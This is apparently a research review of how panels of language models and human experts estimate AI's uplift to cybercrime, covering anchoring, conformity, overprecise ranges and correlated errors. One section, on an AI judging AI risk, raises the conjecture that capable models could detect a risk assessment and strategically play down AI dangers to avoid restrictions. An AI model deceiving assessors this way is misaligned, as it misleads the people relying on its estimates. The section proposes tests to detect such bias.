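Some of what makes a good forecaster should carry over to estimating AI risk, such as weighing base rates and resisting a vivid story. But forecasters on ForecastBench often start with a good answer, because its market questions show them the current market price, which already combines the views of many traders. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that, as of August 11, 442 forecasters had done worse than the price they were shown. After Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested, none had clearly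 beaten it, including the superforecasters. A program that copied the price would have ranked near the top. The closest equivalent in a risk model is the baseline, but copying it amounts to saying that AI has no effect, and that effect is what the model is meant to estimate.

The subject matter differs too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that benchmarks like ForecastBench have not yet targeted the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. The hardest-task question is also conditional, since it asks what would happen if criminals had a certain AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. An ordinary conditional forecast can be scored if its condition comes true, but the condition of the hardest-task question may never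 be met exactly, because an AI that solves every Cybench task up to a certain point and mostly fails beyond it may never exist.

The forecasting record also comes from different systems than the ones used in the cybercrime studies. Alexander writes that the leading AI forecasters are mostly specialized products built around a language model, with general-purpose models about six months behind. The cybercrime studies used general-purpose models from 2025, when the Metaculus professionals were still clearly beating AI forecasters. Newer models may well be better at estimating uplift, but a better forecasting score alone can't establish that.

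### Tests closer to a real attack

Researchers have proposed tests whose answers bear more directly on uplift. Lorenz and Fritz suggest having security professionals attack a system under controlled conditions, and comparing estimates with recorded incidents over the long term. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions from their risk models before an uplift study begins, then compare them with the results. They expect this to be the least noisy test available, because the researchers running the study decide who gets the AI.

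An uplift study would still cover only some of the parameters. It could measure whether people with an AI break into more systems, but not whether more gangs form or whether victims pay more. For those, Murray and colleagues look to the companies that track attacks. One of their ransomware models predicts that each gang will make many more attempts once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, an increase large enough for those companies to notice. The estimates from the human panel and the two language models range from 310 to 900 attempts a year, far enough apart that even rough counts would be informative.

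If attempts stayed near the baseline of 200 after AI systems had reached that level, all three panels would look wrong. An increase would be harder to interpret, because the number of attacks also changes for other reasons, such as arrests or better defenses, and because criminals use several models at once, some freely downloadable and others not. Murray and colleagues therefore advise anyone attempting the comparison to record the abilities of both the best open and the best closed models at each point in time.

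## Which biases are shared with humans, and which are new?

An estimate is biased if it changes because of something that shouldn't matter, such as how many other people disagree with it. Researchers can check for this even when nobody knows the right answer. Human experts have many biases of this kind, and the Delphi method exists partly to limit them. Panels of language models show some of the same biases, though an apparent bias sometimes turns out to be a fault in the question. The main new worry is that an AI is judging how dangerous AI is.

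### Anchoring

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) defines anchoring as a shift in estimates toward an arbitrary value that someone has just seen. Researchers first documented this effect in people in the 1970s.

The ransom question looks like a clear case. With both base models, four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000, the average over all successful attacks, while the human experts started from $550,000, the average among victims who pay. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert also started near $550,000. The table shows the median first-round estimates.

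| Panel | Wording | Easiest task | Hardest task | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Original | $180,000 | $220,000 | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | Reworded | $575,000 | $700,000 | 22% |
| Opus 4.1 | Original | $175,000 | $575,000 | 229% |
| Opus 4.1 | Reworded | $575,000 | $1,000,000 | 74% |
| Human experts | Original | $550,000 | $750,000 | 36% |

The GPT-5.1 panel raised its starting figure by the same percentage, about a fifth, under both wordings. Opus 4.1's starting figure more than tripled with the new wording, but its estimate for the hardest task less than doubled, perhaps because that estimate also depended on how large a ransom can plausibly get. Each figure is the median of only five estimates, so chance may explain part of this.

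However, this isn't anchoring in the usual sense, because neither starting figure was arbitrary. Each is a real average, and the question asks for an adjustment to the baseline. The original question was about all successful attacks, so $165,000 was arguably the better place to start. Lorenz and Fritz treat the other reading as the intended one, and the human experts answered that way too. If either group was drawn to a number just because it was printed on the worksheet, it may have been the humans. In their reasoning, all five GPT-5.1 experts noticed the worksheet's inconsistency and differed only in how they resolved it.

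The case does show that people and language models can read the same question differently, and that their different answers can then look like a disagreement about AI. People also read questions differently from one another. In the comments on SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI researchers write that experts often disagree about what a question means, even when it concerns one narrow step of an attack.

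The evidence for true anchoring in language models comes from other work. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured how numbers placed in a prompt changed the probabilities that six open models gave to possible answers. Most shifts were toward the number, but their size varied a lot between models. The models that scored highest on the paper's measure of anchoring, including Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B, are small and old. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) tested ways to prevent the effect. None removed it completely, but having the model reason before answering helped most.

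*Localizing Anchoring Pathways* also summarizes a 2026 study by Owusu and Feldman, who found that an anchor easily sways models with low confidence in their answers, even when the answers are accurate, while confident models can resist it even when they are wrong. No model has good grounds for confidence about how many ransomware gangs a better AI would create, so anchors probably have the most effect on questions about uplift. This is an inference, since these studies did not use risk models.

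An analyst could test it by adding an irrelevant figure to the worksheet, such as the number of gangs in an unrelated type of crime, and running the panel again. Changing the baseline itself would instead test how far errors in the baseline carry over to the panel's estimates. The ransom figures suggest that with GPT-5.1 they carry over almost completely. SaferAI's baseline of 10 gangs has a plausible range of 1 to 40. If the true number is 20, a panel that adds a fixed percentage to the baseline will give an estimate that is too low by half, though the percentage could still be right.

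### Following the majority

On the ransom question, the Opus 4.1 expert that conformed to the majority lowered its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, 93% of the way to the panel's mean. Its only stated reason was that it had been an outlier. GPT-5.1's expert in the same position kept its estimate.

People's estimates also converge between rounds. By Lorenz and Fritz's measure, the spread of estimates fell by about a quarter in the human ransomware panel, by 61% in Opus 4.1's panel, and by 20% in GPT-5.1's panel, which started with little disagreement.

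Lorenz and Fritz conclude that human experts, like the simulated ones, move toward the panel's average but don't write it down. They found that 50% of Opus 4.1's written reasons and 46% of GPT-5.1's mention the average or other feedback from the panel, compared with 0.6% of the human experts' reasons. Those percentages cover both rounds, and there was no feedback to mention in the first, so nearly every reason the language models gave in the second round must have referred to the panel. Part of the difference is probably due to the setup, because the simulated experts had the panel's feedback in front of them and an instruction to confirm or revise their estimates, while the human experts discussed theirs in a workshop and wrote their reasons later.

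Moving toward the group isn't always a mistake. Eight colleagues with separate careers may well know something that a lone dissenter doesn't. The mediator's summary also includes arguments, and an expert may change its estimate because it finds one convincing. But five copies of one language model have the same knowledge, so agreement among four of them is little more evidence than the estimate of one. In the ransom case, the four agreed because they had all resolved an ambiguity in the same way. Conformity is therefore worse in an LLM panel than in a human one, because the outlier may give the majority as much weight as a human would, even though that majority deserves less.

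A comparison of personas and base models supports this. In the first round of the ransomware questions, two personas running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona running on two different models differed by 4.8 points. After the mediator's summary, the personas on each model nearly agreed, differing by 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4 points.

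Lorenz and Fritz did not separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the arguments. A study could do so by giving some experts only the panel's average and others only its arguments, or by sending every expert a false average. An expert that moved toward the false average without seeing any new argument would clearly be conforming. This would be hard to do with nine busy professionals, but it would cost a few dollars with a language model.

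### Less uplift for a harder task

SaferAI's LLM panel sometimes gave a lower value for a harder task, even though the AI in the hardest-task question can solve the easier ones too. In the nine-scenario study, Murray and colleagues plotted total risk against performance on the two benchmarks. The human experts' estimates formed a steadily rising surface, while the language model's formed a jagged one.

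They offer three explanations. The first is that the model responded to how relevant the task was to the attack step. A hard cryptography puzzle may reveal less about breaking into a company than an easier puzzle about web software. An estimator who thinks only about the named task will then give a lower estimate for the harder puzzle, even though the AI can solve both. Human experts notice this mismatch too. In SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, some objected that a benchmark task had little to do with the step they were estimating. In Lorenz and Fritz's data, 17% of the human experts' reasons address the task's relevance, almost exactly the same share as Opus 4.1's. Yet the human estimates rose steadily, so noticing the mismatch isn't enough to produce the error.

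The second explanation is that the difficulty ranking is wrong and the model's estimates reflect difficulty more accurately. For Cybench, the ranking uses first-solve times, which can be long because a task is tedious, and which come from the fastest team instead of a typical one. If two tasks are in the wrong order, a lower estimate for the supposedly harder one may be sensible. But the prompt stated which tasks the AI could solve, so the answer still contradicts the question as asked. For BountyBench, language models made the ranking, which weakens the argument that a language model's estimates are more accurate than the ranking.

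The third explanation is that the humans, who saw all five tasks at once, may have given rising numbers whether or not they had a reason for each increase. The pilot offers some support, since its participants saw the tasks one at a time and group A's average fell once, although the group had also lost a member in between. Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts saw several tasks together, and their ransom estimates always rose. Opus 4.1 rarely explained such increases. Only 2% of its reasons justify a change from an easier task, compared with 10% of the human reasons and 24% of GPT-5.1's.

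If the third explanation is right, a smooth human curve is not a sign of better judgment, because someone who has decided that each number must be higher than the last will produce one without knowing anything about cybercrime. People also tend to overrate what they can easily picture, such as a brilliant AI hacker at the top of the scale. That could make the human curve too steep as well as too smooth, but neither study tested this.

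An experiment could tell the explanations apart because they predict different results. If the cause is how the tasks were presented, the language model's curve should become smooth when the model is given all the tasks together, and the human curve should become rougher when people see one task each. If the cause is relevance, the drops should occur where the harder task matches the attack step poorly. Until someone runs these tests, the inconsistency is a demonstrated fault in SaferAI's panel, and it is a reasonable guess that humans have a matching hidden fault.

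In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the LLM-based estimates oddly imply that the AI systems of autumn 2025 would reduce the harm. Small drops in several factors add up to a large effect on the total. The language model's explanation was unreliable tools, but part of the cause is mechanical. Murray and colleagues found that the model's plausible ranges were often much narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges it had been given, which can lower the average even if the best guess goes up.

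For example, take a baseline of 200 attempts a year, with limits of 75 and 500. The formula for the PERT distribution gives a mean of

(75 + 4 × 200 + 500) / 6 ≈ 229

Now suppose the language model thinks AI would raise the number of attempts slightly, and answers 205 with limits of 180 and 230. The mean is

(180 + 4 × 205 + 230) / 6 = 205

The model predicted a small increase, but the calculation shows a drop of about 10%. In the espionage scenario, all four main factors (the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage) fell at this level of AI. Some of this decline comes from the shape of a curve, so a reader could mistakenly treat all of it as a finding about spies.

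### Reasons that could support any number

An expert's written reasons are supposed to let others check the estimate. The reasons from both the human and simulated ransomware panels do this badly, since the 11 patterns of reasoning that Lorenz and Fritz looked for hardly helped to predict the size of the uplift.

The table shows how often some of the patterns occurred.

| | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
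|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to the baseline | 15% | 28% | 24% |
| Names a technical limit | 25% | 80% | 62% |
| Names a non-technical limit | 14% | 42% | 34% |
| Makes assumptions about the attackers | 32% | 73% | 51% |
| Expresses real uncertainty | 66% | 95% | 31% |
| Average length in characters | 234 | 736 | 414 |

GPT-5.1's reasons look the most thorough, but they are three times as long as the human ones. An expert who writes two sentences may have thought about police pressure without mentioning it. The low percentages for humans are therefore weak evidence that people considered fewer factors.

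Across all 11 patterns, Opus 4.1's rates were much closer to the humans' than GPT-5.1's were. But its estimates of the number of attacks were much further from the humans' than GPT-5.1's, so a panel can argue like the experts and still reach a very different estimate. Opus 4.1 expressed uncertainty about half as often as the humans and a third as often as GPT-5.1, yet it gave the most extreme estimates of the three, so its confident tone was misleading.

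The reasons may still have influenced the estimates, even though the patterns had only a small effect. The labels record whether a reason mentions a limit, but not how strict the limit is. "The police will stop most new gangs" and "the police will stop a few new gangs" get the same label, though they should lead to very different estimates. Lorenz and Fritz also measured uplift relative to the baseline, so an estimate of 27 gangs counts as 1.7 and one of 175 counts as 16.5. A few values that large can dominate a regression. More detailed labels might predict the estimates better. But a reviewer who only checks whether an expert mentioned the right considerations gets about as little information as the current labels provide.

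The written reasons can also leave out the step that matters, as the ransom case shows. One GPT-5.1 expert wrote out the multiplication that led to $165,000, so a reader could have found the problem there. Opus 4.1's experts left out the multiplication, which appeared only in their longer private reasoning. Anyone who runs such a panel should therefore keep the private reasoning as well as the short explanation.

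The analysis pooled all three panels, so it doesn't show whether people's reasons predict their estimates any better than the models' reasons predict theirs. Follow-up questions may help less with a language model than with a person, though, because the model may produce a new justification that fits the number it already gave.

A language model's stated beliefs can also differ from those implied by its predictions. *AutoElicit* (2024) asked a language model for prior distributions, which describe beliefs about a quantity before seeing the data. It then inferred which priors would explain the same model's predictions when it was given data. The two sets of priors didn't match. Either the stated priors misrepresented the information the model had learned, or the model failed to use that information when predicting. The paper favors the second explanation, which would make asking the model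 for an estimate better than inferring one from its predictions. But the result comes from GPT-3.5, a much older model than the ones in the cybercrime studies.

### What the training data covers

Language models learn from text, so they should know most about what people write about most. There is some evidence for this, but it is weaker than later summaries suggest. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) asked several language models for the typical December temperature and rainfall in 25 large and small cities around the world, and compared the answers with weather records. The models did slightly better on larger cities but showed no strong advantage for English-speaking countries. In many cases, a simple statistical model with only two observations beat the language model's estimate.

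*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* cites this study for a bias toward "well-represented contexts", without mentioning that the bias was slight. It also cites the study as evidence that expert personas improve the output. But when Selby and colleagues asked models to play psychologists from different sub-fields, the sub-field had no noticeable effect. Differences between models were larger than differences between tasks. For example, most models put typical effects in psychology experiments at around 0.2 to 0.25 on a standard scale, while GPT-4 put them at about 0.5. This fits Lorenz and Fritz's finding that the base model matters more than the persona.

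Newer models show a clearer gap in accuracy between subjects. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven language models 400 questions about personality, health and jobs. The researchers calculated the correct answers from raw data, so the models couldn't simply recall a published figure. On questions with percentage answers, the models beat a fixed guess of 50% in 89% of cases for personality traits, but in only 61% for a detailed US health survey. On the health survey, their median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

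Hobor and colleagues call this an anchoring bias toward low values, but no one had given the models a low number, so it looks more like a default answer they give when they lack information. They also report that the models beat the 50% guess almost every time when the true figure was below 20%, but only 58% of the time when it was above 50%. The gap between the two medians is better evidence than this comparison, because almost any low guess beats 50% when the true figure is 10%, while almost no guess does when it is 55%.

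On questions about population statistics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was typically wrong by 80% to 89% of the true value, compared with about 23% for the larger Claude Opus 4.5. Asking the models to think longer did not consistently improve their answers. SaferAI used Sonnet 4.5 for the eight LLM-only scenarios in its nine-scenario study. The errors don't carry over directly, because SaferAI asked about cybercrime parameters and its prompts supplied a baseline that the population questions lacked. Still, SaferAI's LLM panel also gave lower estimates than the human experts, mainly for quantities. Sonnet 4.5 may tend to guess low when it lacks information, which would explain both results. Nobody has tested that explanation, and SaferAI's cautious prompts may instead have lowered the panel's estimates.

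The public record of cybercrime is incomplete because companies hide some attacks, and failed attacks may leave no public trace. *Open Problems* notes that damage estimates vary widely between sources and that incident records often don't mention whether the attackers used AI. A model that has read thousands of reports about successful attacks may well overestimate how often attacks succeed. Human experts read many of the same reports, so they could share this bias. But experts also have cases of their own that never became public, and each of nine people has different gaps in their knowledge. Five personas running on one model all have the same gaps, so averaging their answers can't fill them.

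Letting models search the web for missing facts made their estimates worse overall in a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues. The median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than doubled, and that of Gemini 3 Pro rose by 77%. Only GPT-5.2 seemed to benefit, and chance could explain its improvement. The researchers suggest that searching disrupts models that already know a subject well, but this doesn't easily explain the result for Sonnet 4.5, which had done badly in the main test. A worksheet that someone has checked, like the ones in the cybercrime studies, is probably a safer way to supply the facts.

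### An AI judging the danger of AI

*Open Problems* uses the term "epistemic circularity" for the problem that the tool estimating the risk is the same kind of system as the one creating it. The term covers two different worries.

If language models share a tendency to misjudge what language models can do, a panel of them will repeat the mistake. This could happen at several steps in SaferAI's procedure, where a language model ranks the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, analyzes what each task reveals about an AI's abilities, and estimates how much such an AI would help criminals. If the model overrates the difficulty of one kind of task, the same error could affect all three steps, and the results would then seem to support each other.

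The other worry, raised in *Open Problems*, is that more capable systems may recognize when they are part of a risk assessment and strategically change their answers. A model might play down the dangers of AI because high estimates lead to restrictions. The workshop report gives no example of this, and the cybercrime results don't suggest one. SaferAI's panel gave lower estimates than the human experts, as a model with such a motive might, but Opus 4.1 gave far higher ones. The 2025 models were also estimating the effects of a hypothetical AI, not their own. For now, this is a conjecture about future systems, although it matters more as companies rely more on such estimates.

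Common precautions such as adding personas, rounds or copies of the same model would do little against either problem, because every estimate still comes from that model. Using models from several companies helps if the problem is specific to one of them, but less if it comes from text they all trained on. *Open Problems* recommends combining LLM estimates with human oversight, but a reviewer may not notice when all the estimates lean slightly the same way.

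External measurements, such as uplift studies and counts of real attacks, would help most because they don't depend on any language model's opinion. Comparing the LLM panel with human experts also helps, as long as the experts don't consult a chatbot before answering.

There are also easy ways to check for the problem. For example, an analyst could describe the attackers' helper as a skilled person in one run and as an equally skilled AI in another, then compare the estimated chances that a step succeeds. A large gap would need explaining, though it could be justified, since an AI works faster and makes different mistakes than a person.

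Researchers could also use existing results to check for bias in how models judge their own abilities. In Lorenz and Fritz's leave-one-out tests, some models had to predict their own scores, because Llama 4 Maverick is one of the agents on BountyBench, and GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 are among those on CyberGym. If models consistently predicted lower scores for themselves than other models predicted for them, that would be the first direct sign of such bias. Three models are too few to settle the question, but researchers could run the same test on every new model that appears on a benchmark.

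## Do language models overstate their precision?

A panel's estimate looks precise when each panelist gives a narrow plausible range and their best guesses are close together. Neither guarantees that the estimate is close to the true value. Five panelists could each put the number of ransomware gangs between 25 and 30 and settle on 27 when the true number is 100. Panels of language models are prone to this. Their ranges often miss the true value, and their panelists agree with one another much more than human experts do, largely because they all run on the same base model.

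### Ranges that miss

Lorenz and Fritz ran leave-one-out tests in which a panel of simulated experts estimated a hidden benchmark score, and each expert also gave a plausible range. The ranges contained the true score in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The best guesses were fairly well calibrated, so the problem is the width of the ranges.

How serious this is depends on how the plausible ranges are interpreted. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals, so the ranges can't be checked against a stated percentage. But an analyst who puts them into a risk model has to assume how likely they are to contain the true score. Suppose a panelist's errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 7 percentage points, about what GPT-5.1's panel achieved. A range that extends 3.6 points either side of the best guess would contain the true score 39% of the time,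 and one that extends 9 points would contain it 80% of the time. A 90% range would need to extend 11.5 points on each side, about three times the 3.6 points of the worst ranges.

These questions were also fairly easy, because the panel could see many results of the same kind. Nobody can score a language model's range for the number of gangs, but there is little reason to expect the model to do better on that question.

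SaferAI's procedure also asks how confident each panelist is in the range. Human experts could enter any figure from 50% to 100%, and this figure matters as much as the range. Suppose two experts both put the chance of getting in between 55% and 85%, the first with 50% confidence and the second with 95%. If their beliefs are roughly bell-shaped, the standard deviation is about 22 percentage points for the first expert and about 8 for the second.

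The prompts that Murray and colleagues wrote for the language model are less clear about whether it can choose its own confidence level. In the opening instructions, they ask for a 90% interval whenever the model gives a credible interval, but in the later prompt they ask for a lowest value, a highest value and the model's own confidence in that range. The IDEA protocol lets people choose their confidence level to reduce overconfidence, but a model that follows the opening instructions can't do so.

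Other instructions make the answers look more exact than they are by telling the model not to use only round numbers and to avoid words such as "roughly" and "approximately". An estimate of 71.5% has no better basis than one of 70%, but it looks measured. The results are also stated too precisely. For ransomware against small companies, Murray and colleagues list the most likely yearly loss with the AI of autumn 2025 as $103,297,672.4354. Their 5th percentile is $8.8 million and their 95th is $1.75 billion, so even the first digit is uncertain.

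### Agreement among copies of one model

On the ransomware questions, the final spread of estimates by Lorenz and Fritz's measure was 0.55 within the panel of nine human experts, 0.19 within Opus 4.1's panel, and 0.08 within GPT-5.1's. No other evidence suggests that GPT-5.1's panel is far more accurate than the human experts, so its closer agreement is probably not a sign of accuracy.

Murray and colleagues found the same pattern in SaferAI's panel when they divided the standard deviation by the mean. They suggest that the simulated experts may really agree, or that their personas may be too similar to produce different opinions. The simulated experts also applied uncertainty less consistently across the parameters than the humans did.

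Lorenz and Fritz draw 95% error bars around their panels' results, and readers could easily mistake these for a statement about accuracy. The reworded ransom question shows why they aren't. For the hardest task, GPT-5.1's five experts estimated between $650,000 and $750,000 in the first round, and Opus 4.1's between $900,000 and $1.4 million. The usual formula for the 95% confidence interval of a mean gives

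- $659,000 to $749,000 for GPT-5.1
- $821,000 to $1.44 million for Opus 4.1

These intervals don't overlap, so at least one of them excludes the true value. Each shows how much the average might change if the same model answered again with other personas, but doesn't account for the possibility that the model's estimates are consistently too high or too low.

The choice of base model is a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of persona. On the ransomware questions, the model mattered twice as much as the persona in the first round and about nine times as much after the mediator's summary. Someone who saw only one panel's final answers would find the simulated experts half a point apart and have no sign that another model would have answered differently.

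The personas also had little effect on the estimates in the pilot. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security specialists with identical "superforecasters", the average estimate changed by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 points for Opus 4.1, in opposite directions. The test compared averages, so the varied personas may still have slightly increased the spread of individual answers.

Lorenz and Fritz cite a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues that had already found a similar problem when language models simulated survey respondents. The models' average answers matched those of real respondents, but their answers varied too little around the average. Political surveys and ransomware are very different subjects, and the cybercrime studies used newer models, so the narrow spread probably isn't limited to one subject or one generation of models. In the ransomware studies, though, the averages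 didn't always match either.

### Why more panelists add little

Averaging many estimates reduces error when the estimators make different mistakes. If they tend to make the same ones, the average keeps them. Suppose n panelists are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent panelists:

effective panel size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

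With five panelists and a correlation of 0.8, the result is 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. The table shows other cases, including the 14 simulated experts that Lorenz and Fritz used for sea level and the 50 profiles in the earlier study that SaferAI drew on.

| Panelists | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 14 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
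| No limit | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

The effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many panelists there are. This fits the sea-level result, where 14 copies of GPT-5.1 gave almost the same medians and the same ranges as five did.

Nobody has measured the correlation for questions about uplift, because that would require knowing the true values, but the differences between personas and between base models allow a rough guess. In the first round, personas differed by 2.4 percentage points and base models by 4.8, which gives squares of about 5.8 and 23. If these squares approximate the variances, the base model accounts for (23 − 5.8) / 23, or about 75%, of the variation. Every panelist shares that part, so the correlation is about 0.75 and five panelists count as 1.25 independent ones. The same calculation for the second round gives a correlation of 0.99, so five panelists count as about one.

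This guess comes from only two base models. It also leaves out mistakes that both models make, and including them would raise the correlation. Human experts also share some mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the nine ransomware experts would count as about 2.6 independent experts.

Adding a different base model therefore helps more than adding copies of the same one. Two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.33 independent panelists, which is more than any number of copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.8.

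### From ranges to a distribution of losses

Murray and colleagues carry the panelists' uncertainty through to the total by fitting a beta or PERT distribution to each answer and drawing random values from the distributions. They place each distribution's peak at the best guess, because people asked for a single number tend to give the value they think most likely, not the average.

The Monte Carlo simulation used random draws to produce 100,000 possible yearly losses from ransomware against small companies. Multiplying the most likely values of the nine attack steps would be simpler but misleading. With the AI of autumn 2025, that gives about 11%, whereas the simulation's most likely value for the whole attack is 1.6%, with a 90% range from 0.4% to 15%. The simulation's value is lower because the curves for several steps extend to very low values, and one low value is enough to make the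 whole product small.

Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one panelist. Suppose one expert thinks AI will leave three quantities unchanged and another thinks it will triple each of them. Drawing from one expert at a time gives a product of either 1 or 27 times the baseline, with an average of 14. If the simulation mixed the two experts' answers, 27 would come up only one time in eight, and the average would be 8. Keeping each expert's answers together therefore preserves the effect of their disagreement. Answers from five copies of one language model differ much less, which probably helps explain why SaferAI's panel produced a narrower distribution of losses than the human experts did.

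### When AI appears to reduce the harm

A narrow range can also lower the mean while the best guess rises, as the example of 205 attempts a year showed. The effect is larger when the baseline is more skewed. Take an invented quantity with a baseline best guess of 200, a lower limit of 100 and an upper limit of 1,500. The mean of its PERT distribution is

(100 + 4 × 200 + 1,500) / 6 = 400

A language model then estimates the same quantity for attackers who have an AI. It answers 220, with limits of 150 and 300:

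(150 + 4 × 220 + 300) / 6 ≈ 222

The best guess rose by 10%, but the mean fell by 45% because the model lowered the upper limit. If the model had kept the limit at 1,500, the mean would have risen to 422.

SaferAI's estimates for small companies show a milder version of this. The most likely recovery cost rises 8%, from $703,000 with the AI of autumn 2025 to $761,000 with an AI that can solve every benchmark task, while the 95th percentile falls from $1.84 million to $1.53 million. If we use the 5th and 95th percentiles as rough limits, the formula gives means of $822,000 and $826,000, so the increase almost disappears.

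A narrower range is hard to justify for most quantities. If the number of gangs today could be anywhere from 1 to 40, the number in a world with an AI that doesn't exist yet is at least as uncertain, because uncertainty about the AI's effect adds to uncertainty about the baseline. Probabilities are an exception, because an AI could push one close to 100%, which would leave little room for uncertainty. The table shows the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th for three quantities in the small-company scenario, as estimated by SaferAI's language model.

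| | Baseline | AI of autumn 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 40 | 16 | 12 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 6.7 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Recovery cost | 5.0 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

The estimates of the number of attempts are more uncertain for a more capable AI, as they should be. But the range for the number of gangs shrinks to less than a third of its baseline width by this measure, and the panel had no good grounds for narrowing it.

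Narrow ranges partly explain why AI seemed to reduce the harm from espionage and from ransomware against large companies. The panel itself blamed friction from unreliable tools, which it expected to lower the ransom in the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts accepted that a leading state's hackers could probably limit this friction, but small losses compound. If each of the four main factors falls by 5%, the total falls by about 19%.

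Murray and colleagues think the friction and the narrow ranges worked together. The same combination lowered individual factors in three other scenarios: data theft using bought passwords, the sale of access to hacked companies, and attacks that knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The total still rose in those scenarios because increases in other factors outweighed the drop.

The researchers don't say how much of the fall in harm from espionage came from each cause. An analyst could find out by applying the panel's change in the best guess to the whole baseline curve. In the invented example, the limits would become 110 and 1,650, and the mean would rise to 440. If the harm from espionage still fell, the panel would be predicting that AI hinders spies. If it rose, the apparent benefit would have come from the shape of the curves.

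### Tails that don't grow

When the total is an average, a small chance of a very large loss can account for much of it. To compare how the two panels treated extreme outcomes, Murray and colleagues rescaled the distributions of total loss for ransomware against small companies. They subtracted the median from each distribution and divided by the width of its middle half, which puts small and large losses on the same scale.

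The human distribution had heavier tails the more capable the AI was. This makes sense, since the experts had seen the AI of 2025 at work but had never seen one that solves every task on both benchmarks. The language model's uncertainty was similar at all three capability levels, and lowest for the AI of autumn 2025. For the total loss, though, the ratio of its 95th percentile to its 5th fell from about 200 for that AI to about 96 for the one that solves every task.

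Lorenz and Fritz's panels did better in this respect. On the reworded ransom question, GPT-5.1's gap between the highest and lowest first-round estimates grew from $25,000 for the easiest task to $100,000 for the hardest. Opus 4.1's grew from $20,000 to $500,000. On sea level, both models' ranges widened for later dates and stronger warming, as the human experts' did. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread within a panel shows where the uncertainty is greatest, but not how large it is.

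Human panels have a related problem, because the method asks every panelist about the average. The damage from a typical attack may be well known, but few people can judge intuitively how much the average is raised by rare attacks that may do a thousand times as much damage. The PERT distribution also has a fixed upper limit, which rules out absurd values but gives zero probability to anything above it. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues expect their totals to be too low if real losses have fat tails.

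The ranges, including the one for total loss, also leave out any doubt about the risk model itself. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one critic argued that experts who agree on narrow questions but disagree about the total risk must disagree about how the parts fit together. If so, the critic said, averaging their narrow answers in a structure that the organizers chose would hide most of the uncertainty. SaferAI's researchers replied that experts asked for a total may each be imagining a different scenario, which would make their disagreement hard to interpret. They would like to ask both kinds of question and use the answers about total risk to calibrate the detailed model, but haven't had the time or money.

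### Better signs of uncertainty

Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models, rather than by the panel's final spread. A mediator's summary can bring estimates together without adding any information. This happened when an Opus 4.1 expert dropped its interpretation of the ransom question because it was the outlier. Only a second base model could have shown that the estimate of 27 gangs was fragile, since the other model's first-round average was 176.

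The first-round spread depends heavily on the base model. On the same questions, it was 0.10 for GPT-5.1 and 0.49 for Opus 4.1. Readers can use it to tell which of a model's estimates are less certain than others, but not how far off they might be.

Base models can also agree on a wrong estimate. For sea level in 2050 under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimeters, while the human experts' median was 120. An analyst who relied on agreement between the models would have been confident in a figure about half as large as the experts'. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6, about as much as they differed from the experts' median, so the disagreement would have warned the analyst.

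Tests with known answers could help correct the ranges. If a model's ranges contain the true benchmark score only 39% of the time, an analyst can widen them until they contain it 90% of the time, then widen the model's ranges for attack steps by the same factor. This would take little work, but the factor comes from success rates and may be far too small for counts and dollar amounts.

Murray and colleagues suggest modeling extreme losses separately and telling decision-makers how likely the harm is to exceed a given amount, as well as the average harm to expect. They also want to try more personas and different prompts. Given how little the personas mattered in Lorenz and Fritz's tests, using more base models would probably help more.

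Human experts remain the most independent check, but SaferAI's panel for a single scenario cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. Disagreement between base models can at least help identify which estimates experts should check first. If their time is limited, the number of gangs is a better place to start than the chance of encrypting the data.

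## Is a benchmark score enough to estimate from?

The human and simulated panels both answered the hardest-task question, which describes an AI by a single benchmark task. Their answers are useful if a benchmark's tasks form a single scale of difficulty and an AI's place on that scale shows how much it would help with each part of an attack. Neither condition holds very well, and since April 2026 one of the two scales has been too short for the best AI systems.

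### One scale for every AI

In the nine-scenario study, Murray and colleagues looked for benchmarks whose tasks they could rank by difficulty, so that they could describe an AI by one task instead of by its result on every task. They acknowledge that AI systems don't all pass the tasks in the same order. Suppose an AI solves 22 of Cybench's 40 tasks: the 16 easiest and six harder ones, the hardest of which is the 38th. An analyst who counts solved tasks would place the AI at the 22nd task. One who takes "the hardest task it can solve" literally would choose the 38th, and one who also requires it to solve every easier task would choose the 16th. The same test results could therefore lead to a value from the middle of the curve or from near its top.

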